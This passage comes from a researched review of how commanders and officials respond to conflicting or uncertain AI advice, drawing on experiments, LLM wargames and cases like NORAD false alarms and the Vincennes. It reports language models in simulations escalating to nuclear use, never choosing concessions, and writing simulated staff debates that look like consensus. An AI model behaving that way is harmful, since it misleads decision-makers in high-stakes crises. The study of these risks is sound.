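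The weights need not be equal. If an estimate of 80 per cent seems twice as credible as one of 40 per cent, the combined estimate is 67 per cent. In the Abbottabad debate, the lowest estimate came from a "red team" whose task was to challenge the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given it less weight. They suspect that Obama's 50/50 estimate reflected caution and a common habit of defaulting to even odds on complicated questions.

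Averaging estimates can be better than arguing over them when everyone has the same evidence and more discussion is unlikely to show who is right. Morell said this was the case in 2011 and attributed the differences between estimates to past experience. His own caution came partly from the mistaken assessments of Iraqi weapons nine years earlier. Another meeting could not have established whether that lesson applied to Abbottabad. A weighted average would have used everyone's judgement and given the President one number to compare with his threshold for acting.

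Averaging fails when advisers have different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 per cent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, but an analyst who knew both facts would give a higher estimate than either of them. If the two clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives 84 per cent.

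AI systems often resemble these two analysts. Suppose a warship's signals system puts the chance that an aircraft is hostile at 70 per cent, and its flight-plan system puts it at 20. The average is 45. But if both systems started from a 50 per cent chance and their evidence is independent, the correct combined figure is 37 per cent. If they started from 20 per cent, it is 70, because the flight-plan system's estimate has not moved and only the signals provide evidence. With an action threshold of 50 per cent, the captain should hold fire in the first case and fire in the second. The crew could tell which case applies only if the screens showed each system's starting assumption.

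Friedman and Zeckhauser also want analysts to state how far new information could move an estimate, which they call its responsiveness. They describe several ways in which the same 70 per cent estimate that bin Laden is present might develop over a month. In one, all sources are exhausted, and the estimate is equally likely to end at 60, 70 or 80. In another, there is a 15 per cent chance of learning that he is definitely absent, a 35 per cent chance of learning that he is definitely present, and a 50 per cent chance of learning nothing. Waiting is much more useful in the second situation, but a President who hears only "70 per cent, medium confidence" cannot tell which one he is in.

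Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that by April 2011 the agencies may have used nearly every available means of learning about the compound, while each passing week gave bin Laden more time to notice the surveillance. The probability estimates Obama received differed by more than 50 percentage points, which frustrated him, but he still ordered the raid, and American forces found and killed bin Laden at the compound in early May.

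The raid is evidence against the strongest version of the freezing hypothesis, that conflicting estimates are enough to stop a leader from acting. It cannot rule out the weaker version, that they delay action, since nobody knows whether the raid would have come sooner if the analysts had agreed. The case is also famous because the raid happened, and operations that officials discussed until the chance had passed are much less likely to become public. Obama had months to decide and could question the people who produced the estimates, unlike a captain who has four minutes and is reading three screens.

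### Describing uncertainty to officials

American intelligence estimates have used a scale of seven terms, from "remote" to "almost certainly". The scale is meant to avoid false precision, but Friedman and Zeckhauser object that it hides large differences. If "remote" means anything from 0 to 10 per cent, a reader should treat it as 5 per cent, although the analyst may have meant one in a million. British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, and rate their confidence separately.

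When an estimate comes from an AI system, its users must also decide how far to trust that system. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The team, from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mainly analysts and other government staff. It also ran an exercise about a threat to an election, in which 16 senior officials received invented outputs from an imaginary but technically plausible AI classifier.

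The officials examined the AI's output much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they asked for confirmation from sources they could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They considered its output a good reason to investigate further, but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action. One participant, who knew little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, which excluded some of the others.

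Of the evidence here, this study comes closest to showing senior leaders delaying a decision because of AI, and it involved only one AI system, so there was no conflicting AI advice. But Hughes and colleagues did not report how long decisions took or run the same scenario with human sources alone. Wanting a second source before accusing someone of interfering in an election may simply be good judgement. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge could have changed the officials' behaviour. The study excluded tactical and operational decisions, where there may be no time for confirmation.

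Hughes and colleagues recommend that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to its accuracy and past consistency, then combine these into one confidence rating for the decision-maker, who could request further detail. A single rating suits officials who cannot interpret error rates. With several systems, however, three mediocre models that agree could receive the same middling rating as three good models that contradict one another. A commander who saw only the rating would not know there was a conflict to investigate.

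Little research shows how intelligence staff use such ratings in practice. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, write that it is unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information that AI models generate, or how much it affects their trust and reliance.

### When AI advice discourages "I don't know"

The British officials became more hesitant when they received AI output, but online participants became less so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, including the one in which AI advice almost eliminated the answer "I don't know". In total, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose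 details that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not count as sensible delegation.

In the first experiments, people could guess wrong without penalty. Later ones paid 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". With this payment and a reminder beside every question, people declined to answer 41 per cent of the time without AI and 8 per cent of the time when they could consult it. When the advice appeared automatically, the figures were 39 per cent without AI and 7 per cent with it.

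Under these rules, answering pays only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment with optional advice, people who could consult the AI answered 16 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 27 per cent for those who couldn't. These rates imply an average loss of about 6 cents a question with AI and half a cent without it. The payments made people somewhat more careful, and they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions rather than 5.3.

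People who could use the AI were less accurate but more confident than those who could not. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average without payments was 30 out of 100 for people with no AI and 76 for those who could use it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants checked the AI's answers elsewhere, and they accept that a more reliable AI might have a different effect.

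Saying "I don't know" also differs from delaying, because it ended the question, whereas a commander who waits may still act later. But the result challenges the assumption that AI advice gives people more to doubt. A fluent answer seems to have persuaded many participants that they knew enough to commit themselves, even when they lost nothing by saying "I don't know" and were penalized for a mistake.

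Marcoccia and colleagues observe that an AI model returns one decisive answer, while a web search may turn up conflicting sources that make people pause. They did not test whether a second, dissenting AI would also make people pause. Such a pause would be consistent with the lower confidence people showed when panels of AI advisers split, but lower confidence need not lead to a pause.

### Inferring the effect of conflicting AI advice

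None of these studies gave people both conflicting AI advice and the option to wait, so any conclusion about stalling is an inference from other situations. The most reasonable inference is that conflicting AI advice can contribute to a stall but is unlikely to cause one alone. The laboratory link between difficult choices and delay has not replicated well, people often treat conflicting odds much like a vague range, and Obama acted despite a very wide spread of estimates. But people seem to put off important decisions in general, and experienced commanders can stall when every option is bad. Important decisions with only bad options are common in a military crisis, even when all the AI systems agree.

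Conflicting AI advice would probably matter most to leaders like the British officials, who wanted confirmation before acting on AI output. If a second system disagreed with the first, they would have less reason to act and a reason to consult a third. How long they kept seeking advice would depend partly on whether anyone could say what the next report might change. Commanders more like the online participants might instead adopt whichever answer sounded more certain, or the one closest to their own first guess, and decide too quickly.

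The effect of a long pause also depends on what happens by default. If a strike requires an order, a commander who cannot decide has in effect chosen not to strike, whereas an air-defence system that fires unless someone stops it will fire if the commander hesitates too long.

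## Wargames and crisis simulations

A wargame is a structured simulation of a conflict or crisis in which people or models make the decisions. Trained officers can play one under time pressure, with incomplete information and the freedom to wait. Observers can record which options a team considers, why it rejects some and how long it takes to choose. If a team delays a decision, observers can ask what it was waiting for.

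A wargame cannot show how often something would happen in a real crisis. Players know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, warn that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. If so, games probably understate how often commanders stall. Wargames are also expensive, so most have few players, and the outcome may depend on who took part.

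In most published games about AI, either people face a rival that uses AI, people and models play the same crisis separately, or models play every side. None of these designs gives a commander an AI adviser. Exercises in which military staffs received AI recommendations are more relevant, but they had weaker experimental controls.

### People facing a rival's AI

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. In the scenario, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, players advised Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, apart from one intelligence estimate. One group learned how capable Purple's AI was, while the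 other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

Purple's moves followed a script, so everyone faced the same three rounds: a diplomatic crisis, a limited missile strike on the ally, and conventional attacks on Green's own bases, satellites and early-warning radars. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful those responses were, except that in the third round, players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI chose a more aggressive conventional response.

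CSIS argues that the first-round result goes against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the sample is too small to support much of a conclusion. With about 15 people in each group, a game can reliably detect only differences of around 50 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no choice. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so their answers were not independent. The third-round difference is also uncertain because CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups, and six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time.

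Players who knew little about Purple's AI were willing to slow operations to leave time for diplomacy. Those who knew more discussed attacking Purple's decision systems, partly to slow the crisis and give people a chance to respond. Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its models working from old data and giving worse advice. These experienced players thought delay was worth creating deliberately, but they had no AI advisers of their own, so the games cannot show whether they would have followed an AI's advice.

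In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. In the scenario, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on Arctic oil exports and staged video footage. The players disagreed over whether to keep pressing or show restraint. Some said the speed of the AI's responses put them under constant pressure.

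An enemy's AI could therefore divide a commander's human advisers even if the commander's own systems all agree. The institute designed the game to test how realistic the AI was, not how well the players made decisions, so it is weak evidence about whether such a split causes delay.

### People compared with models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a crisis in 48 teams, then had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same crisis. In the scenario, an American carrier group faced a large number of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Teams first recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned what to do next.

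Over the two moves, teams could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts', compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Where the models differed from people, they also differed from one another. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically. GPT-4 and GPT-4o preferred to gather intelligence, conduct cyber operations and use the weapon only for targeting.

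Lamparth and colleagues also ran the game with and without the President's priorities in the instructions, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. Adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, GPT-4 less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire, and GPT-4o less likely to choose one of them. A staff officer might add the same priorities to a prompt hoping for more cautious advice.

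The models also gave different answers when they first wrote out a discussion between simulated team members instead of stating the team's decision directly. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices and more actions in total. The simulated team members rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they chose. A commander who read such a transcript might think that a staff had debated the question and reached a consensus, when one model had written every part.

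A related game in December 2023 gave nearly the opposite impression. George Mason University adapted a crisis scenario from Stanford's Hoover Institution, where some of Lamparth's team also worked. A human committee and GPT-4 separately played the American side against the same human team playing China. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that the human committee threatened force, imposed wide sanctions and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 tried to limit the confrontation. The China team backed down against the human committee but attacked two Taiwanese island groups when it played GPT-4.

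The game does not establish that GPT-4's caution caused the attack. As Jaffer and Jones acknowledge, there was one game on each side, the players representing China were Americans, and the institute did not fully separate them from the human committee's discussions. Both this game and Lamparth and colleagues' used versions of GPT-4 in a crisis over Taiwan, but commanders might expect a language model to be too timid if they had seen only this game, or too aggressive if they had seen only Lamparth and colleagues' results.

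The George Mason game also suggests a benefit of AI advice. GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. Its members said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had raised them. This is easy to say after a game, when the time pressure is gone. GPT-4 was also unreliable and did not address some of the questions it received.

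More recent models still differ from people, and the gap may widen as a crisis develops. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions as graduate students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. The menus had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, and agreement in the second round was little better than that.

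The models' answers also differed more from one another in the later round. If the same happens with military systems, commanders will get more conflicting advice as a crisis goes on, when earlier choices have narrowed their options. But the students were not experts, and the simulations had no correct answers, so a model whose answers differed from theirs was not necessarily wrong.

### Models as players

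When models play every side, researchers can run many more games and change one feature at a time. The results show how models behave, though staffs may be tempted to use them to predict an enemy's actions.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing, so a commander who used these games to judge whether a rival might give way would have seen no example of it.

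GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario had a deadline. Payne scored escalation on a scale that went up to 1,000, for strategic nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest score in each game was 175 without a deadline, the level for nuclear posturing, and 900 with one, above the level for threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six games without a deadline (17 per cent) and in all eight games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

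League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that an assigned goal could have a similar effect. In their game, AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. At first the players set their own aims, and the crisis ended without war. It also ended without war after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

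League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so chance could account for some of the difference. Their players could write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson don't know which difference between the games mattered. If the goal caused the behaviour, ordinary military planning could trigger it too, because a staff normally gives a planning tool an objective.

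Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, varied a model's settings and prompt while keeping the crisis the same. They had Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, play eight countries over 14 simulated days, and ran each version ten times. They scored each country's actions from −2 for peace talks or disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. One version changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Others added a few dozen words to a prompt of about 1,800.

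| Version | Average escalation score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt (baseline) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Prompt to weigh objectives against risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Elbaum and Panter find this reassuring, since users with no technical background can make a model less escalatory at no cost. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But the same result means that whoever writes the prompt can strongly influence the advice. A lower score does not necessarily mean better advice either. A model that recommended peace talks every day would score very well, even during an invasion, because the game did not measure whether countries achieved their objectives.

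### Using simulations as advice

A single model can give conflicting advice in response to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put written scenarios to eight models and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. On escalation questions, which offered five options, a model chose the same option in all five runs only 43 per cent of the time. Some of the differences were small, such as between threatening conventional force and using it. But in 24 per cent of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. This share ranged from 13 per cent for Gemini to 42 per cent for DeepSeek.

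Answers also varied by model and by the country advised. The share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Across all eight models, the share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of the difference between countries may be sensible, since their nuclear doctrines differ. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show which advice is bad. It also offered no option to request more information, so it cannot show how often the models would have told a leader to wait.

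Consistency is not a reliable sign of good advice. Of the eight models, Gemini was the most consistent on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers. League and Dawson point out that repeated runs of one model do not reveal its bias, so a staff has to compare the model with something else, such as other models, human players or past crises.

Suppose a commander would approve a blockade only if the risk of a nuclear response were below 20 per cent, and the staff uses GPT-5.2 to play the enemy. Going by Payne's results, the estimated risk might be 17 per cent in simulations without a deadline and 100 per cent in simulations with one. A thousand runs without a deadline would shrink the margin of error to about two percentage points, but the commander would still need intelligence about the enemy to judge whether its leaders feel they are running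 out of time.

The commander should therefore ask how the result changed when the staff changed the model, the goal and the deadline. If some versions put the risk above 20 per cent and others below it, the simulation cannot settle the question, and the commander needs to know which assumption changed the result.

Simulations could contribute to a stall because staff can so easily order another batch. According to League and Dawson, AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, while human players would need months to complete dozens. Repeated runs on the same intelligence can show how sensitive a forecast is to its assumptions, but once the staff knows that, further runs are rarely worth a delay. Simulations could also encourage misplaced deference. A staff officer might try several prompts and brief only the result that favours a preferred plan, leaving the commander unaware that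 the other results differed.

### Staffs that received AI recommendations

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and an Air Force team built planning tools in a few weeks, and military crews used the tools in simulated battles.

The second experiment involved matching aircraft and weapons to targets. AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked, and their errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan that used infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather.

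Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official Air Force account, that the tools were about as accurate as people. Both reports could be right, since human plans contain errors too. Henley adds that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time. At that rate, 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid, and an officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need five hours for a single problem. An officer with that many options has to rely on the software's ranking, so saving time in planning may mean giving up proper checks.

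In the third experiment, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans that people wrote in about 19 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The Air Force deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and background documents so that its software could read them. The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, none of which was ready for operational use.

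A human overseer whose own plans work only half the time may struggle to spot the 3 per cent of machine plans that fail. This would matter more if the tool became less accurate, for example because nobody had prepared the data.

Crews became more willing to use the tools as the third experiment went on. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, one lieutenant describes starting out sceptical and coming to see some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. This sounds like calibrated reliance, but it comes from one officer in an official article. Seven teams supplied tools, so crews could in principle have compared rival plans for the same problem, but Henley does not report whether they did or what happened when tools disagreed.

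The Army's 3rd Mobile Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, used language models throughout its staff during a large exercise in Louisiana in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, decided not to use them to develop courses of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). The Air Force's tools were built specifically for planning, which may partly explain why the brigade reached a different view of AI planning.

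The brigade used AI to analyse its mission, draft orders and process more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources in ten days. It could send a first warning order to its units in under half an hour, and Bell said its battalions had their orders 72 hours early, which gave them time to rehearse and build stronger defences. This is the commander's own account, without a comparison brigade, but it suggests that AI can give a staff more time to think. Using AI this way also creates an opportunity for omission errors, because the intelligence section could not have read about 100 reports an hour closely and might have missed a threat that the software failed to highlight.

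At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, the main problem was that officers did not use AI much. A small number of students had access to a language model during four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found that these students used it mostly in the early stages and when working outside their own specialities. An artillery officer was much keener to consult it when playing a logistics or information planner. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they often found its answers redundant and asked one another instead.

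Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to consult AI at set points. That would increase use, but they did not measure whether the advice was good enough to justify the increase. Asking a colleague who knows the subject may have been the better choice. The students' habit of asking colleagues does suggest that a staff given conflicting advice by two AI systems might ignore both and ask a fellow officer.

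The clearest case of deference comes from a game at the US Army War College in July 2025, described in *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026). A team on a course for senior Army staffs had access to Donovan, a system running GPT-4o on a classified network, and asked it for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised it would not work, yet one still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say that relying on the plan delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose.

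This is one of the few recorded delays in a staff exercise with AI advice. It occurred because the team was slow to give up a single recommendation, not because systems conflicted. Too little dissent can therefore delay a decision, as too much can. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and there was no comparable team without AI to show whether the players would otherwise have found a workable plan sooner.

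At another War College exercise that month, students responding to an imagined Chinese cyberattack used the AI but proposed a policy far less aggressive than its first recommendation. Neither they nor the AI considered Taiwan, which the instructor thought they should have. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the way language models reason, and argue that the models cannot offer insights beyond familiar patterns. That seems too strong, because in the George Mason game GPT-4 raised several options the human committee had missed. A more modest conclusion is that an AI assistant may overlook the same issue as the staff using it.

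No account of these games or exercises describes giving a staff conflicting AI recommendations and measuring how it responded. Wilcox and Metcalf open with a fictional scene in which three AI systems bombard an officer with warnings and orders to approve, but the systems don't contradict one another. The split panels in laboratory experiments remain the closest test of conflicting advice.

Organisers could run such a test on military staffs in a wargame with a scripted opponent, as in the CSIS games, so that every team faced the same crisis at the same pace. They would know in advance when new intelligence was due and when each option would expire, so they could distinguish a team waiting for useful intelligence from one that had stalled. They would need far more than 29 players, and some would have to play as whole staffs, because a commander may never hear about a disagreement that a staff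 officer has already settled.

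## Case reports from warning systems, air defence and recent wars

Case reports are the most realistic evidence of how people treat machine advice in a crisis. Unlike wargame players, the people in these incidents believed that missiles were coming or that a hostile aircraft was approaching their ship, and some of them killed people by mistake. But this evidence is also the least controlled, and witnesses explain their decisions after learning the outcome. Governments keep records secret, and the older cases involve conventional computers rather than AI.

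### False alarms at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, indicated a large-scale Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the airborne command post took off without the President. Six minutes after the warning, satellite data had not confirmed the attack.

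The warning was convincing because it looked like a plausible war plan. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that the screens showed an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles, and that the fault did not appear to be local. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. Other command posts received the warning from NORAD, so their agreement did not independently confirm it.

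In the false alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty chip produced false missile counts, and different command centres saw different numbers at different times. This disagreement was useful, because a real attack should have given every centre roughly the same picture. The GAO, the US government's audit office, told Congress in 1985 that the chip cost 46 cents, that lax test procedures had contributed, and that American forces came "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Fixing the chip, the procedures and the test facility cost more than $16 million. An earlier GAO report, *NORAD’s Missile Warning System*, blames poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job.

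Staff reacted less strongly to the false alarm of 6 June 1980 than to the one three days earlier. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, a White House memo written the same day, describes the information in the two warnings as almost identical. The first alarm led to a threat assessment conference, a call to judge whether an attack was real, but staff handled the second without one. Some bomber crews still started their engines, while the airborne command post stayed where it was. Staff had good reason to doubt the computers after the first false alarm, but that doubt would have been dangerous if the second warning had been real.

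Accounts differ on how seriously people took the 1979 alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that top leaders met to assess the threat. But according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), defence officials said at the time that staff were sceptical and did not think the alert urgent enough to notify top government or military officials. The defence officials had an interest in playing the incident down.

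Sources disagree on the date of the best-known story from these alarms. A military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the warning turned out to be false. The National Security Archive dates the assistant's call to 9 November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The later date fits better with the White House memo, which places the first June alarm in the early morning, and with the officials' claim that nobody notified top leaders in 1979.

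### Waiting for a second kind of sensor

The United States confirms missile warnings with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, which officers call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch, and ground radars track the missiles later in flight. Bright sunlight might cause a false reading in a satellite's heat sensor but should not affect a radar, so the two are unlikely to produce the same error at the same time.

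Under the rule, officers don't have to argue about which sensor to trust, because they know in advance how to interpret a disagreement. A missile fired across the Arctic takes about half an hour to arrive, and officers can calculate when it should come into a radar's view. Until then, a satellite warning is unconfirmed, and an empty radar screen is no evidence against it. After that point, an empty screen is strong evidence against the warning.

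Meanwhile, they can take steps that are easy to reverse. Bomber crews can start their engines and shut them down again, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Even reversible steps carry some risk, because an enemy may see them as preparation for an attack. The Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the November 1979 incident.

Requiring both kinds of sensor to report an attack reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed attacks. Suppose each kind detects 90 per cent of attacks, gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of harmless cases and errs independently. Requiring both cuts false alarms from 10 to 1 per cent, but cuts detection from 90 to 81 per cent. Real warning sensors are presumably much better, but the trade-off is the same. An enemy could also exploit the rule by disabling one kind of sensor before attacking.

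The rule also fails if both kinds of data pass through the same faulty equipment. In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars were working, and the errors arose in the computers and communications that handled their data. A fault there could in principle produce a false satellite detection and a matching false radar track. Confirmation is therefore most useful when officers can contact the sensor sites directly.

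Such a rule would be harder to write for AI forecasts. Physics determines when a missile should appear on radar, but there is no comparable deadline for evidence that an enemy general has decided to attack. Two language models that read the same reports also don't count as two kinds of sensor, even if different companies built them.

### Petrov in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched first one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning to be false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but in later accounts Petrov said he called them to report a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

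Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the warning. Five missiles made little sense as an opening attack, because they would leave most Soviet forces able to retaliate. The satellite system was new. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, though this was weak evidence at first because the missiles would not yet have come into view. Petrov relied mostly on how unlikely such an attack was and on his doubts about the system, and he admitted he was far from certain.

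Petrov's override was correct rather than a case of algorithm aversion, because the warning did not deserve to be believed. He also decided within minutes, on incomplete evidence, instead of stalling. But the details come mainly from interviews he gave years later, when he knew he had been right. Other people would also have had to act before the Soviet Union launched anything, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war.

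### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that all 290 people aboard died. The case is used as an example both of automation bias and of people rejecting correct data. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) largely settles which explanation fits. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his team had data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar.

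The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet, and that its transponder sent only a Mode III code, the kind civilian aircraft use. But Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian, although Kahn and colleagues say it did. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that this was a matter for human judgement. A Mode III code did not prove an aircraft was civilian either, because Iranian military aircraft also used such codes and sometimes followed commercial routes.

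A separate device, used to query aircraft transponders, gave a conflicting reading. Its range setting did not automatically follow a moving aircraft. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, but the device kept querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a Mode II code, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, but the operator attributed it to the airliner and announced an F-14.

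Of these cases, this one comes closest to two machines giving a commander's staff conflicting information, and nobody froze. A second sailor, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and got only the civilian code, but remained convinced that it was an F-14. This had some logic, because a fighter can send a civilian code, but the airliner had no equipment for sending Mode II. A genuine military reading would therefore have outweighed any number of civilian ones. The mistake was to attribute the military code to the wrong aircraft. One officer told Captain William Rogers that the aircraft was possibly a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

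The crew then got the aircraft's altitude wrong, although their consoles displayed it correctly. About 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending, when the coordinator's own console would have shown it climbing. The large screens Rogers used could not show altitude in real time. His air-defence adviser passed on the report without checking a nearby console, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

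Fogarty's team never fully explained the false reports. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort data to fit the events they expect. The coordinator may also have read out distances that others heard as altitudes, or confused the two figures on the console.

Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history, adds that Rogers asked about the aircraft by an old track number, 4474, which the computers had reassigned to an American jet that really was descending, at about 450 knots. If Cox is right, the data Rogers received were accurate but described the wrong aircraft. The Department of Defense inquiry found that no two aircraft had shared the airliner's new number, but this does not rule out that Rogers asked about the old one. The inquiry's timeline also shows that an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was 110 nautical miles away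 and moving at 448 knots.

The Vincennes crew trusted one another's spoken reports and did not check them against the radar data. The case is therefore a poor example of automation bias. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. The case is not a clear example of algorithm aversion either, because the crew gave no sign of thinking the radar unreliable.

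Deference to Aegis may have played a larger part on another ship. Cox writes that Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not say so because he assumed the Vincennes had a better picture. The official inquiry records only that Carlson thought the aircraft was not a threat. If Cox is right, Carlson's trust in Aegis kept him from passing on a correct dissenting view.

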